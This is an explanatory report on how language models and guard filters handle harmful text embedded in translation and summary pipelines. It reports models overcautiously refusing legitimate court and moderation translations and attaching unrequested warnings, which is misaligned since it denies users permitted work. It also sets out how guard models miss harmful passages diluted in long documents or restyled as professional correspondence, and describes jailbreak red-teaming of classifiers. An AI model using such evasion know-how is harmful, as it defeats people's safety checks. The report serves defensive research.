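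The results by category partly fit this explanation. The two violence categories contain 15% of the texts but account for about half of the increase in harmful responses from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's rule allows the assistant to transform gore, among other material. On sexual content, GPT-5.2 produced fewer harmful responses than GPT-4 Turbo.

Other results do not fit this explanation. The rate for extending a harmful text rose from 0.120 to 0.354, and the rate for suggesting ways to spread its content rose from 0.051 to 0.179. OpenAI's exception covers neither task, since both call for new material. GPT-5.2's groundedness score for extension was 4.14, the lowest of the nine models, so it probably added more new material than the others did. Texts containing or encouraging instructions for self-harm account for about a quarter of the overall increase, and it is hard to see why a company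 would want more such responses. Some of these responses may have been supportive answers that the Moderation API mislabelled, but the errors would have to be very uneven to explain a threefold rise.

Gemini 3 Pro's results also suggest that the newest models take the text's content into account. Across the nine tasks, it gave an average of 0.6 harmful responses per text on self-harm instructions and 7.2 per text depicting graphic violence. The task instructions were identical, so the difference must have come from the content. The model seems to have treated dangerous advice and violent description very differently, as many human editors would. Chu and colleagues' definition counts both as in-content harm. It also counts an accurate translation of a message in which the writer plans self-harm, even if the translation is for a parent who needs to read it.

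### What refusal costs with real documents

Models may respond differently to generated passages without any context than to the documents people actually use. To check part of this, Chu and colleagues had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the web forum 4chan, then compared the 184 pairs in which the rewritten post was still harmful. GPT-5.2 gave 3.27 harmful responses per real post and 3.20 per rewritten post, and the other models' results were similarly close. Machine rewriting therefore made little difference to how the models responded to forum posts. The comparison does not show that the 1,357 texts resemble the leaflets, letters and reports that reach an office assistant, and Chu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates.

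Their texts were also harmful throughout. Real documents often mix harmful and harmless text, and several of the older models refused less often when harmful text made up a smaller part of the input. The main reported rates could therefore underestimate how often those models process harmful material in long files.

In the Swiss court study, the requests were legitimate, so a refusal counted as a failure. Wuhrmann and colleagues chose the 100 passages for their severity, and 89 concerned sexual offences or minors. Qwen3 never refused, while Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus each refused at most 0.2% of requests for either task. Rulings describe crimes in order to judge them, and models may detect this purpose. That could partly explain why certain models refused more often on generated texts.

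A model can also interfere with a task without refusing it. Gemma 4 attached a warning or comment about the sensitive content to 26.5% of its translations. Court staff can find such remarks distracting, and may see them as attempts to influence how they judge the case. Neither a count of refusals nor the measure that Chu and colleagues used would have detected these remarks.

The court's experience shows how hard it is to remove unwanted refusals without also removing wanted ones. With Llama 3.3, a one-sentence system prompt explaining that the model worked for the court halved the refusal rate on a selected set of requests. Altering the model to suppress refusal eliminated refusals on the benchmark, but also made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests elsewhere. That may be acceptable on a court's closed internal system, but not in a public service.

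Refusals can make it harder for moderators to detect harmful content. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates posts into English so that an English classifier can look for abuse. When the translator was Llama 3, the safest model in Chu and colleagues' table, it refused to translate some of the toxic posts, so the classifier never received posts it was supposed to find. A version of Llama 3 trained further for translation refused less often in every language.

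Instructions meant to improve accuracy can also lead a model to refuse. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating posts written by ordinary users, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests from two collections once the prompt included guidelines for translators. The researchers thought the model probably refused because the guidelines told it to preserve profanity. A professional translator would consider that part of being faithful to the original, but the model apparently treated it as a warning sign.

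Refusals are also partly random. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each request three times and attributed 27% of the variation in outcomes to chance. Chu and colleagues reduced the randomness setting almost to zero and found stable answers in a small check. Chance therefore affects their comparison between models less, but a user of an ordinary assistant may get a refusal the first time and a translation when repeating the same request.

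### Newer models

OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, so Chu and colleagues' figures no longer describe its best one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives results for difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI ran these tests without its outside safeguards, as Chu and colleagues did in their main experiment. GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety evaluation. It also refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer unnecessary caveats.

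These results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would do better on the nine tasks, because OpenAI scores a response as safe if OpenAI's policies allow it. GPT-6 Astra could have improved by that standard while producing more of the translations that Chu and colleagues count as harmful.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 also leave this question open. In the model's July 2026 system card, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful single-message requests and one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. But a request to translate an attached document is not harmful in itself, so a model could do well on both measures and still translate nearly everything it receives.

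## What do content filters catch when harmful text sits inside a longer document?

Many products put a content filter around the model, so a leaflet that the model would translate may never reach it. How well the filter works depends on how much harmless text surrounds the leaflet. When Chu and colleagues put the guard model Llama Guard 3 in front of GPT-5.2 and submitted each of 94 hateful texts alone, none led to a harmful translation. When they placed each text among ordinary news passages, about three quarters did.

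### From a text to a verdict

A typical content filter scores a text in each of several categories, such as hate or violence, and a threshold turns each score into a decision. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. OpenAI sets the thresholds for its Moderation API, while Microsoft lets customers set them for its Azure filter. In each category, customers can block everything from low severity upward, only medium and high, or only high, and they can choose different settings for prompts and answers. They need Microsoft's approval to turn blocking off.

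If the filter blocks a prompt, the application receives an error. If it blocks an answer, the application usually receives no text, but an application that displays the answer while the model is still writing may already have shown the user the first part. When the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error note inside the response. A company that translates thousands of files overnight could miss this unless its developers check for the note.

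When a model translates a document, the filter can check the text in two languages, first in the prompt and then in the answer. Microsoft trained and tested its classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. A harmful leaflet in Somali might pass the check on the prompt, but the filter then checks the English translation, and the classifiers were trained on English. Summaries also need a check on the answer. Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce harmful content when summarising, and advises customers to evaluate their filter settings before launch.

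Microsoft's *guardrails overview* lists two further checkpoints for agents, both in preview: what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. A retrieved file can arrive as a tool's response, so a check on only the user's message would miss it. If a customer gives an agent its own filter settings, they completely replace the model's, so an agent whose settings omit violence at the tool-response checkpoint will read retrieved files without any check for violent content.

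Guard models such as Llama Guard answer in words, whereas other services return scores. Llama Guard receives the text with a description of what to look for, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". It calculates a score for both answers and picks the higher one, but a developer who sees only the answer cannot tell a narrow verdict from a clear one. Some guard models have a middle option, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", and the operator decides whether that counts as unsafe.

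Most guard models in production have 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), according to *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026). Running one delays every request, and changing its policy requires collecting new examples and retraining it. Smaller classifiers can perform nearly as well on standard tests. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one that is 23 to 90 times smaller than the guard models it was compared with, yet scored within 1.7 points of the best of them at judging prompts.

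### One verdict on a mixed document

Chu and colleagues tested four filters: the first three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API. The only task was translation, and the texts were the 94 in their hate category. Each filter checked each text alone, then within a whole document that also contained three news passages of 250 to 350 words each, and then with that document split into chunks of at most 300 words. People judged whether the resulting translations were harmful.

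These are the harmful response rates for GPT-5.2 behind each filter:

| Filter | Text alone | Among news passages, checked whole | Among news passages, checked in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.053 | 0.894 | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.000 | 0.957 | 0.170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.000 | 0.755 | 0.032 |
| Moderation API | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

GPT-5.2 produced harmful translations of 71 of the 94 texts when Llama Guard 3 checked the whole document, and of three when it checked the document in chunks. With the Moderation API as the filter, the numbers were five for whole documents and one for chunks.

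A harmful translation occurs only when the filter misses the text and the model translates it. With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, Gemma's harmful translation rate for whole documents was only 0.096, largely because Gemma itself refused many of the texts. Qwen3 had the highest rate, 0.787, so Llama Guard 3 must have missed at least 74 of the 94 texts.

The Moderation API had an advantage in this test because Chu and colleagues had kept only texts that it flagged. This selection removed any hateful texts that the API tends to miss, and made it almost certain to catch the remaining texts when they stood alone. The selection probably helped the API with the mixed documents too.

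The Llama Guard models had no such help, yet versions 2 and 3 caught every harmful translation when the text stood alone. On the 600 human-labelled responses, both versions were about as accurate as the Moderation API. The large gap on mixed documents may therefore reflect a real difference in how the filters handle surrounding text, but a fair comparison would need texts that none of them had selected. Filters that return scores don't always perform well, and Chu and colleagues left out Google's Perspective API, which also returns scores, because it performed so poorly.

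All 94 documents contained the same three news passages, so the results could depend partly on those passages. Chu and colleagues also didn't run any harmless documents through the filters, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarm rates.

Newer guard models have the same weakness. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 of them in 15 configurations. They inserted short passages, some harmful and some harmless, into Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The average detection rate fell from 73% for the shortest documents to 23% for the longest. The models differed greatly, as these detection rates show:

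| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

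The supplier's 20,000-token report would be roughly 15,000 words long. At about that length, Llama Guard 3 caught fewer than one in six harmful passages, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught nearly four in five. Llama Guard 4 is newer than Llama Guard 3 but did worse at every length in the table.

False alarm rates changed much less on average, rising by about one percentage point. However, WildGuard failed to give a readable verdict on 40% of the longest documents, and NVIDIA's NemotronGuardV3 failed on 36%. Chen and colleagues counted these outputs as errors. In a real pipeline, the developer has to decide whether to block a file that gets no verdict or let it through.

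The main cause seems to be that the harmful passage makes up too little of the guard model's input. A guard model classifies a document by weighing all its tokens, and the weights always add up to one, so more harmless text leaves less weight for the harmful passage. In the six models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the weight on that passage was three to five times smaller in the longest documents than in the shortest. The score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe", and in many cases the classification changed.

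Chen and colleagues also filled whole documents with copies of the same harmful passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. The detection rate fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest documents, compared with 51 points when harmless text filled the space. Length therefore lowers detection on its own, but dilution lowers it more. An average-length text from Chu and colleagues would make up only 1.6% of the supplier's report.

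Inserting a passage into an encyclopaedia article is artificial. The choice of surrounding text mattered somewhat, with detection two to four points better when the Wikipedia text was on a related topic. But six of the guard models still lost 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversations, computer code or Chinese text. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a test closer to office work, in which harmful material may sit in a case description, its metadata or a comment thread.

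Even a little harmless text can change a filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models acting as filters on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia extracts attached, as a search-based assistant might attach them. The verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, in 24% of cases. Verdicts on harmless questions also changed.

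In these tests a single extract had most of the effect, and using up to ten made little further difference for most of the models. Dilution explains only part of this. One extract of at least 1,000 characters is already longer than a short question, but if dilution were the whole explanation, ten extracts should have had a much larger effect than one. The guard models may also be sensitive to the unfamiliar format, since they are trained mostly on plain questions and answers. She and colleagues tried giving the models more time to reason and telling them that the prompt contained retrieved documents, but neither helped much.

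### Checking the document in pieces

Splitting a document into chunks makes a harmful passage a larger share of the filter's input. Developers often have to split the text anyway. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which describes the service behind the Azure filter, gives a default limit of 10,000 characters for each text a developer submits directly. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. If the software cuts the text at the limit, nothing after the cut gets checked.

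LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes how LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to different model providers, splits text of more than 10,000 characters and sends each piece to Microsoft's service. If the service flags any piece, LiteLLM blocks the whole request. At about four characters per token, LiteLLM would split the supplier's report into at least eight pieces. Each could still contain well over 1,000 words, enough to dilute a harmful paragraph, so meeting the service's length limit does not necessarily solve the problem Chen and colleagues found.

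Chen and colleagues tried much smaller chunks, from 64 to 512 words. They scored the results out of 100, combining the detection rate with the share of flags that were correct. For the longest documents, six guard models averaged 40 when they processed the text whole and between 76 and 78 at every chunk size. Chunking slightly lowered the average for the shortest documents. Ronchetti found a similar benefit from checking windows of text with a filter that uses a model's internal states.

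A boundary between chunks can still cut a harmful passage in two. *HaloGuard 1.0* overlaps the windows so that text near the edge of one appears further inside the next. With windows of 1,024 tokens that start every 512 tokens, the supplier's report would need 39 checks instead of 20. Developers can run this slower scan in the background to help find abuse, but it doesn't stop an answer the user has already received.

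Chunking would cause many false alarms even if the filter erred half as often as in the earlier example of the supplier's report. Suppose a pipeline divides each document into 30 chunks, the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and one flag blocks the document. If the errors are independent, the chance that a clean document passes all 30 checks is 0.995 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 86%. The filter therefore blocks about 14% of clean documents:

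1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14

If ten documents in 10,000 were harmful and the filter caught them all, only about one in 140 flagged documents would be harmful. A book-length file of 300 chunks would have a 78% chance of a false alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate for a 30-chunk document at 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 3,000.

Errors in real documents also cluster by subject. A report on domestic abuse may contain twenty passages that a filter would mistake for violence, while a coffee machine manual may contain none. This clustering lowers the overall false alarm rate below 14%, but it concentrates the errors on courts, charities, historians and moderators. If the errors clustered perfectly, the filter would wrongly block only 0.5% of clean documents, but those documents might belong to the same few users every time.

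In tests by Chen and colleagues, chunking raised the average false alarm rate of six guard models from 16.9% to 29.4%, with settings chosen for each document length. Both figures are high partly because some of the harmless passages were designed to resemble harmful requests. But the surrounding Wikipedia text was less likely to cause false alarms than ordinary business documents would be, because Chen and colleagues had removed every piece that any of a set of guard models flagged. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many more false alarms chunking would cause in an office that processes contracts and reports.

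Splitting a document into chunks also removes context, which can make a quotation look harmful when the document condemns it, and can also hide real harm. Suppose one page calls for violence against an official and a later page gives the official's home address. The address looks harmless on its own, and a filter that processes only that chunk cannot connect it with the threat. Overlapping windows help only if the two passages are close together.

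When a filter flags one chunk of a document, the pipeline could send that chunk and the surrounding pages to a slower model or a person for a second check instead of blocking the document. This would restore some context and reduce false alarms, but it would not help detect harm that no single chunk reveals.

### Harmless text that filters block

A filter can block harmless documents even when its classifiers work as intended. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes neutral references to known mass shootings and terrorist groups, as well as references to genocide and the Holocaust that neither endorse nor glorify them. A filter set to block medium severity and above could therefore reject a history lesson or a news archive. The definitions are not entirely consistent, since Microsoft also rates violence-related terms as safe in contexts that include history, education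 and media.

The customer could block only high-severity violence, which would let the history lesson through. But Microsoft's medium level also covers instructions for hurting or killing someone, so those would get through too. To allow the lesson and still block the instructions, the customer would need another classifier, or a rule that takes into account who is using the application and why.

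The strictest setting, which blocks everything from low severity upward, creates a similar problem for self-harm. Microsoft's example of low-severity content is a message from someone who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. A counselling service that used this setting while translating messages from clients would block messages like this one, which its staff most need to read.

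Microsoft advises customers whose legitimate content gets blocked to test different severity settings and to contact its support team if the problem persists. But its newer documentation labels the setting that flags content of low severity and above "least restrictive", although that setting flags the most. A developer who trusts the label could make the filter stricter while trying to relax it.

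The text that sets off a filter may come from the prompt sent with a document. Drupal, a widely used program for building websites, has an AI translation module whose default prompt told the model to treat any later attempt to trick it as a prompt injection and discard it. When the model ran on Azure, the filter rejected the prompt. In *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, the user svendecabooter reported the problem with GPT-4 and GPT-5 and found that translation worked without the warning. The proposed fix was to delete that sentence from the default prompt.

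The error message did not identify which classifier had triggered it. Most likely, the jailbreak classifier misclassified a warning about attacks as an attack. The content of the web page made no difference, because the module sent the same warning with every translation. Testing the filter on documents would have revealed the fault only if the developers had also included the module's own instructions.

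## How can a system inspect text that appears only partway through the work?

A filter that checks only the input file and the final answer can miss harmful text that the system produces in between. Published work has shown that harmful meaning sometimes appears only after a model decodes or translates the input, or assembles its parts. Developers can add checks inside the pipeline, but each check has access to different information.

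### One letter, four checks

Suppose a theatre in Izmir writes in Turkish to a British company that hires out stage props. It explains that the prop pistol jams, that the general has to die before the interval, and that the theatre needs a replacement by Friday. An employee who reads no Turkish asks the assistant for a short English summary. The pipeline extracts the text, and a model drafts a full English translation and then writes the summary from it.

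| What the check reads | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The extracted Turkish text | That the letter mentions a pistol and a death, if the filter handles Turkish well | What the employee asked for |
| The draft translation | The same, in the language that most filters handle best | Whether the translation is right |
| The model's internal states as it writes | Whether they resemble states recorded on harmful examples | Why the score is high or low |
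| The summary, the request and the letter together | That the employee wanted a summary, and that the pistol belongs to a play | Whether the theatre exists |

If the translator drops the word "prop", the draft looks like an order for a gun. The summary alone might look like one too, since "the customer needs a working pistol by Friday" fairly summarizes the letter. The mistake is obvious only when the check also includes the original letter.

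False alarms add up across checks as they do across chunks. Four independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless letters would together block almost 4% of them.

### Converting the text before checking it

A system can first put the text into a standard form, so that a filter does not have to recognise every unusual way of writing the same word. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a study of defences for a protocol that connects models to tools, describes a simple filter that standardises the characters, decodes common encodings, and checks four versions of each input, including the original, against 93 patterns.

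Keeping the original text matters because conversion can destroy evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and converted text, raising an alert if the conversion removed invisible characters, and logging what it removed. Ordinary business letters rarely need such characters, so their presence can be suspicious even when the remaining words are harmless.

Conversion takes almost no computing time. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of the related problem of detecting AI-written text, found it effective when applied at the moment of checking. Converting the training examples as well was a mistake, because it removed the disguised text the detector could have learned from. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a conversion step cut the success rate of character-based attacks from 36.2% to 2.3% but left the rate for some other kinds of attack unchanged.

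A conversion designed for English can also damage other languages. The procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* strips accents, which rarely matters in English. But in Turkish, *ön* means "front" and *on* means "ten", so a filter that checks only the stripped version of the theatre's letter may be checking different words from those in the original.

Translating everything into English is a more ambitious conversion. The case for it is that many guard models work far better in English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports scores out of 100 that combine the detection rate with the share of flags that were correct, on a collection of toxic prompts in many languages:

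| Guard model | English | French | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 74.8 | 53.1 | 17.3 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 72.5 | 53.4 | 21.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict) | 92.1 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 46.6 |

Translating Arabic text into English before checking it might help WildGuard a great deal, but it would help Qwen3Guard little and would risk translation errors. In languages other than English, guards mostly err by missing harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several guards flag too little in these languages, so their flags are usually correct but their detection rates fall sharply.

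These scores are useful for comparing guards within one study but not across studies. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same guards on the same collection and reported 64 for Llama Guard 3 and 96 for PolyGuard, while *OpenGuardrails* reported averages of 46.6 and 80.9. The two studies may have used different languages or settings.

Training the guard on more languages is the main alternative to translation. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a guard with multilingual training averaged 81.7, while an English guard built on the same model averaged 64.2. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on only 13 of them, relying on the resemblance within each group to cover the rest. Developers still have to test each language their users write in because, as *HaloGuard 1.0* points out, a strong English score cannot show that a guard applies the same boundary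 between safe and harmful text in other languages.

There is much less evidence on how well translating first works. In the abuse-detection system described earlier, the translator refused to translate some toxic posts, so the English classifier never received them. Mistranslation is the other risk. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to harmful requests in ten languages. They separated the general difficulty of each language from the extra difficulty of particular requests in that language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, but severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases. A good average quality score therefore doesn't rule out serious failures, since losing one word can change how a letter is classified.

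Safeguards are not always strongest in English. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family, failed most often in English. They measured models' refusals rather than separate filters, so the finding applies most directly to pipelines that rely on the model itself to stop.

Zhao and colleagues argue that machine translation also loses local expressions and cultural meanings that affect whether a text is harmful, so they built their test from 17 regulatory sources in the original languages. They found that style can matter as much as language. When they rewrote harmful requests as professional correspondence, Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 34% to 3% and PolyGuard's from 67% to 21%. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 94% to 72%, but it had the advantage of receiving the relevant rule with each request. The low rates are partly due to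 the inclusion of rules on how companies develop and deploy AI, which most guards were not designed to enforce. The results still suggest that guards may miss harmful requests in office pipelines, where nearly all text is in a professional style.

### Checking drafts, extracts and tool results

A pipeline can also run a filter on its intermediate text. In the theatre example, the filter would check the full draft translation as well as the summary. This matters if the pipeline does anything else with the draft, such as saving it to a shared folder, because a harmful translation can have a harmless-looking summary.

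*guardscope* (2026) describes existing toolkits that let a developer set a sequence of checks on the input, the output and the actions a system takes. Deciding how often to check is difficult because an agent may call tools dozens of times during one job, and each check adds a delay.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) avoids most of that delay by checking once, just before the agent delivers its reply. A separate program copies the agent's activity to a guard as it happens, so the guard has the user's request, the tool calls, the results and the draft reply, which is far more context than a prompt-only filter has. But the agent has already used its tools by then, so although the check can withhold a harmful summary, it cannot recall an email the agent has sent.

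Guards that check each step can stop an action before it happens, but their verdicts may depend on details that should not matter. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 recorded steps from banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic and left everything else in English. The action under review was the same in every language, so its safety did not change.

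Most of the small and specialised guards still changed some verdicts when the language of the request changed. ShieldAgent, a guard trained specifically to judge agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, 10.5 percentage points more than when only the spacing changed. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, while detection fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion. One Turkish instruction raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

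The extra changes were concentrated in steps where the agent's own notes restated the request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger think the guards were reacting to the mismatch between languages. If so, a pipeline that translates only some of its text could create the same problem, and mixed languages are normal in translation work.

The largest models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant shift, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in every language. Gemini's verdicts also stayed the same when the researchers removed the request. This consistency had a drawback, because a guard that does not use the request cannot detect an action that is generally safe but not what the user asked for.

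Checking intermediate text also creates a privacy problem. The guard needs a copy of the text, and if the developer keeps that copy to investigate flags, text that would otherwise exist for only a few seconds stays in a log. If the text comes from a medical letter or a payroll file, the log could expose information to an administrator who doesn't have permission to open the original. An employee who asked for a summary of the file may not know that an intermediate draft existed.

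*guardscope* mentions components that find and redact sensitive details in tool data, which reduces the exposure. But redaction can also remove information the guard needs. In the earlier example of a document that calls for violence against an official, redacting the home address would hide the most dangerous part. A developer could run the check on the full text, keep only the verdict and the location of the flagged passage, and delete the rest. Anyone who later reviews the flag would have to reopen the source file with the proper permission, and might have to repeat the translation.

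### Asking a model to state the purpose first

Some systems have a model state what a request is for before the system acts on it. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) introduced a two-stage version in which the model first describes the essential intention behind the request, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, and then uses that description to answer. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) also describes a form that uses less compute by putting both stages into one prompt.

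*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) uses a separate analyser that reads the whole conversation, since a harmful purpose may emerge gradually, and explains its reasoning before deciding. It decides by vote, and one verdict must lead by at least two votes. Otherwise, the analyser reconsiders the request along with the competing explanations. If the verdict is malicious, the system automatically refuses the request without passing it to the main model.

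This method uses a lot of computation to check an ordinary document. In the two-stage version, the model writes an extra text for every request, and the voting version needs at least two verdicts before the main work can begin. The method can also make a model too cautious. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* reports that a related defence, which adds reminders around the prompt, has high refusal rates on harmless requests that look alarming.

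The larger weakness of intent analysis for document work is that the request and the document can have different purposes. For the theatre's letter, a correct statement of intent would say that the employee wants to understand a message from a customer. If the employee had attached a violent group's leaflet, much the same statement would be equally correct. Analysing intent therefore suits jailbreaks, where the request itself is harmful, better than in-content harm. The models that checked a text before translating it did so well partly because the instruction directed them to the text.

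### Judging the answer together with the input

The most thoroughly tested checks on answers come from Anthropic, which developed them to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write thousands of example exchanges. The researchers paraphrase and translate these to add variety, then train two classifiers on the results.

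One classifier reads the prompt, and a second reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited outsiders to break a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers also found an error in the surrounding software that made the classifier less useful by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after it had flagged an answer.

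Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that a revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a public demonstration in February 2025, the system withstood attacks for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

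The first version judged the prompt and the answer separately, but later testing found harmful exchanges that looked innocent unless both were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first and then checks each new batch of the answer together with the prompt. This also helps harmless users. In the theatre example, a classifier that reads only the answer might stop it at "the general has to die", before the words "in the second act" arrive. An exchange classifier also has the theatre's letter, which mentions the play.

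Running a larger classifier on everything increased computation by half, so the researchers added a first stage that needs less computation. It screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can be oversensitive. In the final system, an activation probe does the screening and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The system then uses both the probe and the classifier to decide.

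| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer judged separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

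A serious vulnerability here is an attack that answered more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the first version. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by more than half, but there were only 15 discoveries across both systems. If the systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, two or fewer of the 15 would fall to the exchange classifier by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

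Four attacks got the first version to answer all the questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's result may therefore depend on who tested it.

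The reduction in cost is much clearer. Anthropic puts the final system's cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also says the refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original, but that comparison uses the earlier figure of 0.38%. Refusals fell by about a third from the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for the first version, and the two middle systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

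One refusal in 2,000 exchanges is a very low rate, but it is an average over everything people ask Claude, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so a company that translates safety sheets for chemical plants should expect a higher rate and would have to measure it. These classifiers also cover only one group of dangers, so we can infer little from the results about detecting hateful leaflets or messages about self-harm.

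Other researchers have worked on checking answers as they are generated. *FreoStream* (2026) describes guards that judge each new token in light of the request and the answer so far, and reports that they tend to block sensitive but harmless text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to predict from a partial answer whether harmful text will follow, so that it can intervene before that text appears. Both approaches matter most in chat, where someone reads the answer as it is generated. A pipeline that translates files overnight can wait for the whole text and check it once, with its full context.

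### Reading the model's internal states

As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers at each layer. An activation probe takes some of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned from examples, and adds up the results to get a score. The model already produces these numbers, so the probe adds very little computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites probes as needing about a million times less computation than a separate language model used as a monitor.

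Probes are useful for intermediate text because they don't need the words to state the harmful meaning. If a model has worked out what a passage means, its internal states may contain some trace of that meaning before it writes anything. Early results can look excellent, but they vary by benchmark. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B that scored 99 out of 100 on one benchmark and 83 and 84 on two others.

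In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, and tests on very long ones exposed a serious weakness. In the long prompts, the request sat beside large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

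| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any short stretch | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest single-token scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |

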